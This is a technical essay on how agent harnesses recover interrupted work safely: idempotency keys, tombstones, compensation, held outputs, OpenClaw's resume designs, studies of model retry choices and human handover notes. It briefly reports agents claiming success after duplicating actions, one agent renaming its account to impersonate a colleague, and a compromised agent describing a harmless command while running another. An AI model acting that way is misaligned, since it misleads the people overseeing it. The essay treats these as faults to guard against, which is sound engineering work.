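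Sharma then killed and restarted a real process that used a simulated payment service. In all six scenarios where the key expired too early, the service charged twice, although both requests carried the same key. When the service kept the key long enough, it charged once. Tests that simulated outages of up to five minutes would have found only 15% of such duration faults in Sharma's configurations, and finding all of them required simulating outages of up to 12 hours.

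An agent can wait much longer for a person than for an outage to end. Suppose the shop moves to a payment service that accepts keys, and the agent sends the $150 refund at 4 p.m. on Friday but loses the reply. The refund goes through, but the harness has no record of it, so it stops and asks a manager for approval. The manager approves at 5 p.m. on Monday, and the harness resends the request with its original key, which is now 73 hours old.

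The result depends on how long the service keeps keys. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, Lead Bank, the payment service Elements and the payroll company Plane document these periods:

| Service | How long it keeps a key | A repeat after 73 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, first version of its interface | At least 24 hours | May run as a new request |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | Runs as a new request |
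| Elements | 72 hours | Runs as a new request |
| Stripe, second version | 30 days | Recognised |
| Plane | May expire after 30 days | Recognised |

For the first version of its API, Stripe advises callers not to retry an unresolved request after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one. They should look up the outcome instead and, if they can't establish it, contact Stripe before repeating the operation. The harness should therefore record when it first used the key. If a manager's approval arrives after the key may have expired, the harness should search for Friday's refund instead of sending another refund request. The harness's tombstones cannot replace the expired key, because the harness never received confirmation that the refund had succeeded.

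Operators can also limit how old resumed work may be. An earlier version of OpenClaw closed subagent runs that had been interrupted for more than two hours instead of resuming them. A service could likewise reject any request older than the retention period for its markers, much as Active Directory's strict mode rejects changes from an out-of-date server. The service would then never treat an old request as new just because its marker was gone. Each request would need to carry its original creation time, which retries must not update.

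### Costs and clearing

For most agent systems, saving storage is a weak reason to delete tombstones early. A tombstone needs only the operation's name, its outcome, the time and the reason. At 200 bytes each, 10,000 tombstones a day would take up about 730 MB a year. The harness can discard the rest of the job's data, as OpenClaw did with the contents of failed messages after settling them.

A mistaken tombstone can do more harm because it blocks legitimate work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents use, computes a key from selected inputs and uses it to detect repeats for 24 hours by default. Like other content keys, this key could block a legitimate second refund on the same day. Keeping keys longer prevents more duplicates but also blocks legitimate repeats for longer. OpenClaw's deployment tokens can block legitimate work too. When a supervisor first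 sets a token, runs that started without one do not recover from a crash, and their queued messages never run.

An operator therefore needs a way to clear a tombstone, and the harness should record who cleared it, when and why. Clearing should add an entry instead of deleting the original, so that the history remains.

OpenClaw had to clear many tombstones at once when it retired its earlier recovery system after version 2026.10.9. The upgrade backs up the original database, clears obsolete claims and issues a warning that identifies each conversation. If a final reply was still pending, the upgrade records its outcome as unknown and does not send it again. If a claim does not match the run named in the tombstone, the upgrade leaves it in place and asks the operator to inspect it.

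An operator might clear the mark on a failed complaint after fixing the bug that caused the failure, or reopen one that a manager cancelled by mistake. In either case, the run should keep its original keys and the times of its earlier attempts. The operator should not clear a receipt for a completed refund or the mark on a used approval. If the shop owes the customer another refund, that refund needs its own key and approval.

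## Undoing effects or holding them back

Keys, journals and tombstones keep a restarted agent from repeating an action, but they don't help with a job that should no longer go ahead. Suppose the complaints agent refunds $150 and emails the customer, and then the ticket system returns an error when the agent tries to close the ticket, because the ticket names a different order. The agent has refunded the wrong customer. The harness can try to offset the steps already taken, which is called compensation. Alternatively, it could have held some steps back until the rest of the job had succeeded.

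### Compensation in reverse order

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard form of compensation in 1987, for database transactions that run for so long that they lock out other users. They split such a transaction into a series of short steps, called a saga, and paired each step with a compensating one. A saga with steps T₁ to Tₙ either runs to the end or, if it fails after step j, runs the compensations backwards:

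T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $150 | Charge the customer $150 | Two entries on the customer's statement |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has both emails |
| Close the ticket | None, because the step failed | Nothing |

Undoing the steps in reverse order helps here because the correction goes out before the charge, so the customer knows why they are being charged. But the first email stays in the customer's inbox, and the customer may already have spent the refund.

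Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to recover forwards, by resuming from a saved point and finishing the remaining steps. This is usually the better response to a crash. If the refund was correct and the process crashed before sending the email, the agent should send the email.

### When the compensation is also in doubt

If the $150 charge times out and the harness sends it again, the customer may pay $300. A compensation therefore needs its own journal entry and retry ceiling, and an idempotency key different from the refund's.

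A compensation can also arrive before the action it is meant to offset. If a charge is sent to offset a refund that is still in transit, the charge may arrive first. A request to cancel that particular refund is safer than a new charge, because the service can refuse the request if the refund doesn't exist. The service should then keep a record of the cancellation, called a tombstone, so that it also refuses the refund if the refund arrives later.

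*UndoBench* lists a fault during compensation among its five kinds of failure, but its experiments do not include one. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test in *Atomix*, using a runtime that groups tool calls and settles them together. They made compensations fail 30% of the time. In 43 of 600 trials, the runtime left effects it should have undone, and it reported all 43 as unresolved. A version without this reporting left effects behind in 36 trials and recorded all 36 as clean. A harness that records only that it ran the compensation could make the same mistake.

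### Holding back what cannot be undone

Researchers who study how to restore crashed programs from checkpoints, a field Elnozahy and others surveyed in 2002, call the underlying difficulty the output commit problem. Programs that exchange messages can all return to an earlier state together, but printing a page or dispensing cash can't be undone. Before the system sends anything to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that no later crash can force it back to a point before the output.

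An agent's harness needs a stricter rule because it may abandon a job for reasons other than a crash. It can save the email in a durable outbox and send it only after the other steps have succeeded. If the ticket system rejects the complaints agent's request, the harness discards the email and has only the refund to undo.

Atomix uses both methods. In its main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. Once all the calls have returned, Atomix stops accepting new calls for that group. It then waits for earlier work on the same records to finish, checks that nothing the agent read has changed, and releases the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

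Mohammadi and colleagues compared this design with simplified versions of other methods, using 500 emails that should not have gone out because the job failed or the agent abandoned it.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods that held emails back also sent no unwanted ones, so the benefit comes from holding emails back, not from anything unique to Atomix. Those two methods needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

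Holding effects back matters less when a task has few irreversible steps. On 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, with faults injected into 30% of tool calls, Atomix finished 57% of tasks cleanly, checkpoint replay 53%, and sagas 7%. The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay could easily be due to chance.

### What an agent cannot hold back

A harness can't hold back a call if the agent needs the result to continue. The payment service might decline the refund, or return a reference number that belongs in the email. If the harness held the refund and returned only "queued", the agent would have to write the email without knowing whether the refund was accepted or what its reference number was. The refund therefore has to run first, with a compensating action ready to undo it, and the email should come last.

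Some services let the caller make a reservation and later confirm or cancel it. The agent gets its answer from the reservation, and the harness holds back only the confirmation. But no form of staging helps when the complaints agent emails the customer to ask which item broke, because the agent can't continue until the customer has read the email and replied.

File changes are easier to undo, because the harness can give the agent a private copy of the files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that applies changes to such a copy, where the agent can read its unfinished work, and holds outside actions in an outbox. The paper tests recovery from five scripted failures, three times each. The runtime removed every change, in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. Resetting the files with Git, a common version control tool, left a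 median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue in any trial. With Git's cleanup command added, the work could continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git did not restore changed file permissions. The trials involved no language model and tested only the recovery of local state.

Holding actions back also lets the harness check them together. Cordon's main purpose is security, for example stopping an agent from reading a password in a log and posting a summary that reveals it. In one test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky jobs before they took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built those jobs around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the result is weak evidence about other risks.

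Releasing a held action is still a call to an outside service, and the process can crash in the middle of it. Cordon's recovery rules depend on how far the job had got:

| State after the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that anything ran | Cancels the job |
| Commands partly run | Asks for manual review |
| Checks under way | Runs the checks again |
| Approved, but file changes not all applied | Finishes if the files match the saved plan; otherwise rolls back |
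| Outside action already dispatched | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed to complete |

In the last case, the outcome is as uncertain as after any other interrupted call. Holding actions back until the end shortens the period in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it. A job with two held emails can also send one and fail to send the other. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no runtime can prevent this unless the services themselves cooperate, so Atomix records which action went out and which failed.

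### When later work depends on the step

Undoing one step can invalidate another that the harness leaves in place. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. If the proposals were based on an outdated calendar, the software can undo the first step and run it again, but the invitations still name the old time. Similarly, if the complaints agent looked up the wrong order, repeating the lookup doesn't correct the refund.

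DART checks for such dependencies before it restores a step. It identifies the failed step and looks for the latest checkpoint in that step that it can restore without invalidating finished work or going back past an effect the developer has marked as irreversible. In one test, an agent submitted a scheduling form and then failed while displaying the result. Restoring the step to its beginning failed. DART restored a checkpoint from after the submission and repeated one action, whereas rerunning the whole task repeated 26.

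In 47 recovery decisions across five kinds of task, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. An audit found no unsafe restores and no unnecessary blocks, although the audit relied on rules the researchers wrote themselves.

DART reruns the whole task when it finds no acceptable checkpoint, and this fallback is its weak point for agents with outside effects. Yang and colleagues describe it as safe but wasteful, but a full rerun could cause the complaints agent to issue a second refund. A harness should use the fallback only if every completed action is safe to repeat, and otherwise stop.

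DART also needs an agent whose steps follow an explicit plan. According to *AgentRewind* (2026), this limits its use on open-ended tasks. AgentRewind instead restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts that the agent can take into account.

### What the developer has to supply

None of the three systems can work out by itself how to undo an arbitrary tool call.

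| System | What the developer supplies | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | For each tool, the records it touches, a key, the class of its effect, and code to undo or release the effect where needed | Errors can let unwanted effects through |
| Cordon | For each tool, what it reads and writes, its outside effects, and what needs approval | Cordon rejects a call it can't describe, or records that the call fell outside its protection |
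| DART | For each kind of step, how to identify it, when it is finished, its inputs and outputs, and which effects permit a restore | If DART can't identify the failed step, it reruns the whole task |

Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced three such errors into Atomix and ran 200 trials of each. Missing undo code left 35 unwanted effects, assigning the wrong class let 17 irreversible actions through, and an incomplete list of records produced 66 conflicts. Preparing the settings can take little time. In the only timed session, one reviewer prepared DART's settings for the scheduling task in 27 minutes.

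UndoBench gives some indication of how well recovery works without this information. Its tools had no registered inverse actions, so it left sagas out of its main comparison. It included EvoUndo, a recovery method that can use inverse actions, but gave it none, nor any way to query the services. After a lost reply, EvoUndo recovered 43.9% of the runs that the agent could complete without a fault, barely more than simple retries did.

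Changes that stop halfway are harder still. UndoBench interrupted four workflows mid-change, and retrying, idempotency keys and EvoUndo recovered none of them. Checking before retrying recovered 26% of cases, all in a cloud deployment where the check found the new service running and the agent only had to redirect traffic to it. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked further work, and the check-first method had no step for removing it. A harness may therefore detect the damage but have no safe way to repair it.

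*Always-On Agents*, which covers 435 works, describes rollback as the rarest capability for handling an agent's stored state. Those works are a selection of the literature, so the finding doesn't show how many deployed agents can undo their work.

### When stopping is better than undoing

Compensation requires the harness to know which effects happened. Let q be the chance that the refund went through, W the cost of charging a customer who never received it, and S the cost of stopping to find out. Compensating immediately costs less on average only if

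(1 − q) × W < S

If a wrongful charge costs $150 and stopping costs $5, charging the customer is justified only if the refund is at least about 97% likely to have happened. A timeout provides far less certainty than that, and a wrongful charge probably costs more than $150, since the customer has already complained once.

Deletions carry a similar risk. Suppose an agent creates an address labelled "Home" for a customer and the reply gets lost. If the harness tries to undo this by deleting the address labelled "Home", it may delete one the customer saved years ago. Deleting by the new address's identifier would prevent this, but the service usually sends the identifier in the reply, which was lost. Where the service allows it, the harness should choose the identifier itself and save it before sending the request. Some of the harmful recoveries in AppWorld emptied users' baskets in a similar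 way.

Restoring an old value can also erase newer work. If an agent changes a delivery address and the customer then corrects it, restoring the original address discards the correction. The harness should save the old value before the agent's edit and restore it only if the record's version number has not changed since that edit.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state often does not stop it from repeating an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of these runs involved answering research questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that handle payments.

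They also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would have left the account renamed. To reverse the change, a harness would need a record of the old name and some sign that the renaming was a mistake.

A harness should therefore undo an effect automatically only if it has proof that the effect happened, can name that exact effect in the undo request, and has confirmed that no later work depends on it. Otherwise it should stop and keep the evidence. UndoBench offers some support for stopping. In seven workflows where a method had no way to check for the effect, it did not resend the request and caused no duplicates. But every action in that test had already taken effect, so stopping was always the right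 choice. If the requests had been lost, stopping would have left the work incomplete.

Stopping to wait for a person can also be expensive. If an agent has rented a server by mistake, waiting until Monday adds a weekend of charges. If the agent has the server's identifier and nothing else uses the server, the harness should shut it down at once and leave deleting its disk to someone who can check what is on it.

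## Who decides whether to resume: fixed rules or the model

After a restart, a harness has to make one decision about each interrupted job, based on records that may include a journal, tombstones, leases and a count of earlier attempts. It can follow fixed rules that a developer wrote in advance, or it can restart the agent and let the model decide what to do. Between July and November 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw moved most of the way from fixed rules to letting the model decide.

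### When a retry is justified

The hardest part of the decision is whether to send an unconfirmed request again. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if a valid key protects it, or if the first attempt has finished without effect in every state of the world that fits the evidence. In symbols:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
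|---|---|
| a | The proposed retry, including its key or the lack of one |
| o | What the harness has observed, such as a timeout and then an empty list of refunds |
| c | What the service guarantees about its keys and its queries |
| W(o, c) | Every state of the world that fits both o and c |
| ProtectedReplay(a, c) | The service guarantees that this key prevents a second effect of the same request |
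| Terminal(w) | In state w, the first attempt has ended and cannot take effect later |
| EffectFree(w) | In state w, the first attempt has had no effect |

Suppose the complaints agent's refund request times out and a lookup then finds no refund. If new refunds can take time to appear in the list, three states are possible. The table shows how many refunds the customer ends up with in each.

| What the agent does | The request failed for good | The request is still on its way | The refund happened, but the list lags |
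|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying without the original key is unjustified even when it happens to work, because it gives the right result in only one of the three states and the agent can't tell which state it is in.

Read literally, the formula would permit a retry when the evidence is contradictory, because a condition on "every state" is automatically true when there are no states to check. Suppose the journal contains the payment service's receipt for the refund, but a lookup that the service guarantees to be accurate shows that the refund never ran. No state of the world fits both. Liu and colleagues therefore require the caller to reject the contradiction as an error.

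The rule also leaves out probability. Even if 999 out of 1,000 such timeouts come from requests that failed for good, the rule forbids an unprotected retry because of the remaining one. That is sensible for a refund but too strict for an alert to an engineer, where a second copy does little harm. An operator can mark such alerts as repeatable in advance and keep the strict rule for everything else.

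### An ordered procedure

The retry rule covers a single call. Whether the whole job should resume also depends on who owns it, how often it has failed, and what has changed since it stopped. A harness can put these questions in a fixed order:

| Step | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tombstone | Has the job finished, or has someone cancelled it or given it up? | If so, leave it closed |
| 2. Ownership | Does another worker hold a current lease? | If so, leave the job to that worker; if not, claim it |
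| 3. Attempts left | Has the job used all its recovery attempts? | If so, human review; if not, count one now |
| 4. Permissions | Does the person who asked for the work still have access, and do the approvals still stand? | If not, human review |
| 5. Last unconfirmed operation | May the harness repeat it? | If so, or if there is none, go on; if not, see the next table |
| 6. Age | Has the interruption lasted longer than this kind of job allows? | If so, resume with read-only tools; if not, resume |

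The harness should make no change outside itself until the job has passed all six steps. This applies even to a refund protected by a key. The key prevents a second payment, but if the original request was lost, resending it makes the first payment, even if a manager has since withdrawn approval. The permission check comes before any step that lets the agent read, because even a lookup can show customer data to someone who has lost access to it.

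Step 5 depends on the type of operation:

| Last unconfirmed operation | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| None, or the journal proves that the request never left | Goes on to step 6 |
| A lookup, or a change that a second run would leave as it is | Goes on, and repeats it if the job resumes |
| A request with a version condition, or with a key that the service still keeps | Goes on, and resends the saved request if the job resumes |
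| An unprotected request that the harness knows how to look up | Checks first |
| An unprotected request with no prepared lookup, where the agent's tools might find evidence | Resumes with read-only tools |
| An unprotected request that leaves nothing to read | Sends the job to human review |

If several operations lack results, the harness should classify each one and take the most cautious outcome.

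To check first, the harness queries the service, saves the answer in the journal and repeats step 5. If the harness finds the effect, the operation is confirmed. If it finds nothing, it can treat the operation as never done only if the service guarantees that the original request can no longer take effect. Without that guarantee, the job goes to a person.

To resume with read-only tools, the harness starts the agent but blocks every tool that can change anything. The agent investigates and reports what it finds. The harness unblocks the blocked tools once it has confirmed the finding itself or a person has accepted it. If the agent reports that it found no refund, that only means its lookup returned nothing, so the report doesn't justify sending another refund.

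### Three interrupted refunds

The shop has moved to a payment service that keeps keys for 24 hours. At 2:00 p.m. an operator installs a new version of the harness, and the old process dies just after sending the $150 refund. The new process starts at 2:10. There is no tombstone, the old worker's lease has expired, this is the first recovery, and the manager's approval still stands. The journal has no result for the refund, but it has the request and its key, so the job passes step 5. The ten-minute delay is well within the limit for a complaint, so the job resumes. The harness resends the saved request and receives "refunded $150", whether the money moved at 2:00 or at 2:10. The agent then emails the customer.

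**A refund without a key.** The same crash happens with the shop's current service, which doesn't accept keys. The harness put the complaint number in the refund's note, so it can search for that refund, and step 5 leads to a check. If the search finds the refund, the harness records it and the agent moves on to the email. If the search finds nothing, the next step depends on the service's guarantees. With the two-minute limit and 30-second lag from the earlier example, an empty list after ten minutes means the refund failed for good, so the harness may send it again. Without such a guarantee, the first request might still be on its way, so the harness sends the case to human review.

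Suppose the process dies at 5 p.m. on Friday, after the agent has looked up the order but before the journal records any intention to refund. The machine stays off until Monday. The job passes step 5 because no operation is unconfirmed. But the customer phoned on Saturday, and a colleague made the $150 refund by hand. If the agent continued, it would send a second refund under a new key, and the payment service would accept it. Step 6 prevents this. The weekend is longer than the time limit for a complaint, so the agent resumes with read-only tools and finds Saturday's refund.

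The retry rule offers no protection in the last case, because it applies only to duplicates of the agent's own request and can't detect that someone else has already done the work.

### OpenClaw's three designs

OpenClaw's agents run inside a long-lived server process, and its documentation describes three successive ways of recovering their conversations after that process restarts.

| | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
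|---|---|---|---|
| Planned restart | Waits up to 5 minutes for running work | Waits up to 5 minutes for running work | Stops running work promptly |
| Side effect with an unknown outcome | Asks the user to resend the request | Resumes with restart-safe tools, except in Full Access sessions | Resumes with an instruction to check |
| Limit on recovery | Three tries | Three attempts, counted across restarts, then a tombstone | One message for each interrupted run |

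In July, OpenClaw sent each interrupted agent a message a few seconds after a restart, telling it to continue from its existing transcript. It first checked whether the end of the transcript was safe to continue from. If not, for example because the agent had stopped at an approval that was now out of date, the agent posted a short notice asking the user to resend the last request.

A later July version of OpenClaw made an exception for interrupted work in its Code Mode feature if the work was read-only from the start. The server rebuilt this work from the transcript and limited it to core tools that the developers had audited as read-only and plugin tools explicitly marked as safe to replay. This limit applied even if the model omitted the flag marking the work as restart-safe. For work with side effects, OpenClaw still sent a resend notice "rather than risking a duplicate write".

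The notice prevents an automatic duplicate, but the user must then decide whether to resend the request, and may have even less information than the harness about what was completed. Suppose the refund went through just before the crash. If a shop employee sees the notice and asks the agent again to handle the complaint, the agent may treat this as new work and issue a second refund. A resend notice is safe only if it lists what may already have happened.

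The September release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.9.2* present resuming eligible interrupted tasks as a reliability improvement. By then, OpenClaw continued in many cases where it had previously issued a resend notice, including when an approval was out of date. If a side effect was uncertain, the agent normally resumed with only restart-safe tools so it could investigate and report.

Sessions with the Full Access permission kept their usual tools so the agent could "inspect the outcome and finish the task". The server never automatically repeated the interrupted call or treated a missing result as success, but the agent itself could still send the refund again. The restriction was therefore weakest for the agents that could do the most damage, although their operators had chosen to give them that access.

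The September design recorded the agent's final replies in something close to a journal. Before the messaging tool sent a reply, the server saved an entry saying it intended to deliver it. The server turned the entry into a permanent receipt if delivery was confirmed and cleared it if failure was confirmed. If a crash left the outcome unknown, the agent resumed with restart-safe tools and could report the uncertainty without sending the message again.

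Other calls had less protection. If an interrupted turn contained a tool call with no result, the server left that call out of the next query to the model. If the call was a refund, the query then lacked the clearest sign that the refund might already have been requested.

The server counted each recovery attempt before starting it. It removed an attempt from the count only if the request was explicitly refused before acceptance, and kept it if the outcome was uncertain. After three counted attempts, the server closed the conversation with a tombstone, and the user had to start a new one. The server closed a conversation sooner, however little work remained, if the agent could reply only through the messaging tool and the server could not reconstruct the agent's permission to send.

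By November, OpenClaw had retired this subsystem, after version 2026.10.9. An interrupted agent now receives one message with an instruction to "check the current state of anything that was in progress" before repeating it, and then to continue. The agent can use any tools its current permissions allow. The documentation says that effects "are not guaranteed exactly once" and gives no reason for the change.

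The new design also interrupts more work. Under the September design, a refund call running when an update began had up to five minutes to finish. Under the November design, the server aborts running work promptly and normally gives an agent about two seconds to deliver a partial reply.

Fixed rules still determine whether a run resumes and on whose authority. If the server recorded who made the interrupted request, it checks that person's sign-in and access again. If either has ended, the recovery fails, and the server never substitutes another user or an administrator. Each interrupted run can trigger only one recovery message. Subagents no longer resume independently; their parent receives the message and inspects what they did. Of the six steps, OpenClaw applies fixed rules to ownership and permissions, and lets the model decide what to do about the last unconfirmed operation.

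According to the November documentation, an interrupted OpenClaw agent that was also waiting for a background command receives two messages and may reply twice. OpenClaw accepts this "rare, visible, recoverable" duplicate so that restart recovery does not depend on background process reporting. That tradeoff is reasonable for a chat reply, but a duplicate refund is harder to notice and undo.

### How old is too old

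In July and September, OpenClaw closed any subagent run that had been interrupted more than two hours earlier. According to the July documentation, this was so that a server down overnight would not "resurrect stale work". The September version made clear that the two hours were counted from the interruption, so a task that had been running all day could still resume if it had stopped a few minutes earlier.

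In November, OpenClaw stopped using elapsed time to decide which crashed runs may resume. The server keeps a record of each period it has been running and of how that period ended. After a crash, it resumes a run only if the run began in a period that crashed and that it has not yet recovered. This keeps out runs left over from older crashes. But it doesn't account for how long the server was down, so a complaint interrupted on Friday could resume on Monday with full use of its tools. (One time limit remains for the first upgrade from the old system, which resumes certain interrupted conversations only if their last update was within the previous six hours.)

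A single limit does not suit all work. Two hours is far too long for an alert about an outage that engineers may have fixed in ten minutes, and needlessly short for a complaint that the shop has promised to answer within two days. The limit should depend on the job, and a good test is how soon someone else is likely to do the work, because that is what made the weekend refund dangerous.

### What changes a model's decision

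If the model decides whether to repeat a call, it should base that decision on the evidence and the service's guarantees. In two studies run on October 30 and 31, 2026, Liu and colleagues found that wording and layout can also affect the decision.

In the first study, the one with the stray key, retrying with the original key was always safe. The study also tested a third description of the invalid key, which warned that the key was unrelated. The table shows what GPT-5.6 Luna did in 40 decisions for each version.

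| Description of the invalid key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, used the original key in all 40 decisions under every version.

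The contrast held when Liu and colleagues wrote three more descriptions of each kind. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the description included "recovery key", compared with 113 of 120 when the wording was neutral. Small differences in the warnings' wording also affected its choices. Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was "not suggested for use", but in 25 of 40 when it was "not an endorsement". With the original "Unrelated" wording, swapping the names of the two keys raised the count from 7 of 20 to 15 of 20.

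These results also show that counting duplicates is a poor way to compare recovery designs. Luna caused no duplicates under either the "Alternative" or the "Unrelated" description, but under "Unrelated" it left nearly half the tasks unresolved when it could safely have finished them. Counting successful endings can also mislead, because it can hide unsafe decisions. Liu and colleagues replayed each decision in the three states that fit the evidence. Under the "Candidate" description, 41 of the 120 replays ended with exactly one effect and a completed recovery. In 11 of those, Luna had used the invalid key and succeeded only because the first attempt had failed permanently.

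The second study tested whether the order of the options affects the models' decisions. In each prompt, no key was available, a lookup had found nothing, and the model had four options: retry, stop, wait, or leave unresolved. Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, each made 384 decisions, covering all 24 possible orders. Half the prompts included a statement that the evidence was weak.

| Model | Evidence labelled weak | Retries when "retry" came first | Retries when it came later |
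|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 58% | 85% |

Nearly all of the drop came from two of the four tasks, and its cause is unclear. The overall rate probably matters more for recovery. Terra, which made no mistakes in the first study, chose to retry in 358 of 384 decisions in the second. None of those retries meets the rule, since there was no key and the lookup proved nothing. Liu and colleagues do not count them as errors, because nothing in the prompts indicated that a lookup could be out of date or that the first request could still take effect.

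A strong model may thus follow the retry rule only when it has the service's guarantees. This matters for OpenClaw's November message, which contains an instruction to check but nothing about what an empty result proves. An agent that followed it exactly could look for a refund seconds after a restart, find none and send a second one while the first was still being processed.

Both studies used the same four simple tasks and a single decision per trial, so caution in these trials may not predict caution over a longer run. In a supporting test, Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet in Li's much longer episodes it duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that declines to retry at one point can still retry several steps later.

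### Dividing the decision

With fixed rules, the same records always lead to the same decision. A team can test each branch before deployment and, after an incident, trace why the harness sent or withheld a refund. The rules also don't change when someone rewords a prompt or installs a different model.

Fixed rules leave some work unfinished. A developer has to foresee each kind of interruption, and work interrupted in any other way gets a tombstone or waits for review. OpenClaw's September documentation already had separate provisions for aborted turns, undelivered replies, interrupted extensions and conversations limited to the messaging tool, but OpenClaw still closed some conversations that a person could easily have finished. If a server crash sends 50 complaints to review overnight, most of the customers may be waiting for refunds that were never in doubt.

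A model can handle situations that no rule covers. Suppose an agent's process dies while it is writing five related files. After the restart, it can see that three exist, notice that the third stops mid-sentence, and finish the job. For files and local processes, checking the current state usually shows what happened, so an instruction to check first may be enough. Checking is less reliable with outside services whose data lags or whose requests can arrive late. Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strong models in Li's tests, duplicated 25% of late commits.

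OpenClaw's documentation doesn't report how often each design stranded or duplicated work, so its history doesn't show which was best. But the evidence on late commits and wording supports giving the two decisions to different parts of the system. The harness should apply the six steps and enforce the retry rule on each call, so that the model cannot repeat the refund until the rule permits it. Within those limits, the model can investigate and continue any work that does not depend on the uncertain call.

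The resume message should then include the facts the model needs: that the agent sent a $150 refund request at 2:00 p.m., that it received no reply, whether the request included a key, and how long the service may take to act on it. The message should not include keys from other operations.

A model's investigation can save a person a lot of time. The model might find an email from the customer thanking the shop for the refund, which a prepared query to the payment service would miss. The harness can then search for the matching payment and settle the case. If the model finds nothing, even after a thorough search, the refund may still be on its way, so the harness should keep the refund tool blocked.

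## Handing interrupted work to a person

A job goes to a person when neither the harness's rules nor a read-only investigation can settle whether it can resume. Suppose the complaints agent crashes just after sending the $150 refund to the shop's current payment service, a search finds no record of the refund, and the service sets no limit on delays. A manager then has to decide what the agent should do.

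### The handover note

The harness could simply ask, "Complaint 2231 was interrupted. Continue?" If the manager answers "yes", the harness can't tell whether to retry the refund or move on to the email, and the manager may not even know that a refund is in doubt. A handover note for the same case could look like this:

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended action | Refund $150.00 to the card used for order 5518, for item 2 (broken lamp). The request carried no key. |
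| Confirmed | A manager approved this refund at 1:50 p.m. The harness recorded its intention to send it at 2:00. The agent has not emailed the customer or closed the ticket. |
| Unknown | Whether the payment service has made the refund, or still will. |
| Checks | Searches at 2:10 and 2:40 found no refund marked "2231". This does not prove that the request failed, because the service may act on it late. |
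| If you answer "it happened" | The agent emails the customer. If you are wrong, the shop has promised money it never sent. |
| If you answer "it did not happen" | The harness sends one new refund. If the first is only late, the customer gets $300. |
| If you wait | No money moves from our side. The next payment statement arrives at 9 a.m. tomorrow. |

The harness should fill in the note from its journal and the service's replies, not from the model's account, because agents often report success after duplicating an action. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) proposes a similar rule for coding agents, under which software outside the agent writes the approval prompt from the real action, because a compromised agent can describe a harmless command and run a different one.

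Weng's prototype let through 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary Unix tools, without a warning. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect. Trusting more tools would reduce those warnings but let more misuse through. A refund is easier to describe than a shell command because its recipient and amount are separate fields.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file that it had built from data the user wanted kept private. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt:

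| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

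A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people faster at finding an agent's errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved one harmful command 64.7% of the time, although a log just above the prompt showed that it sent data to an outside server. The harness should therefore put the unknown outcome right beside the choices.

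### Answers that survive the next restart

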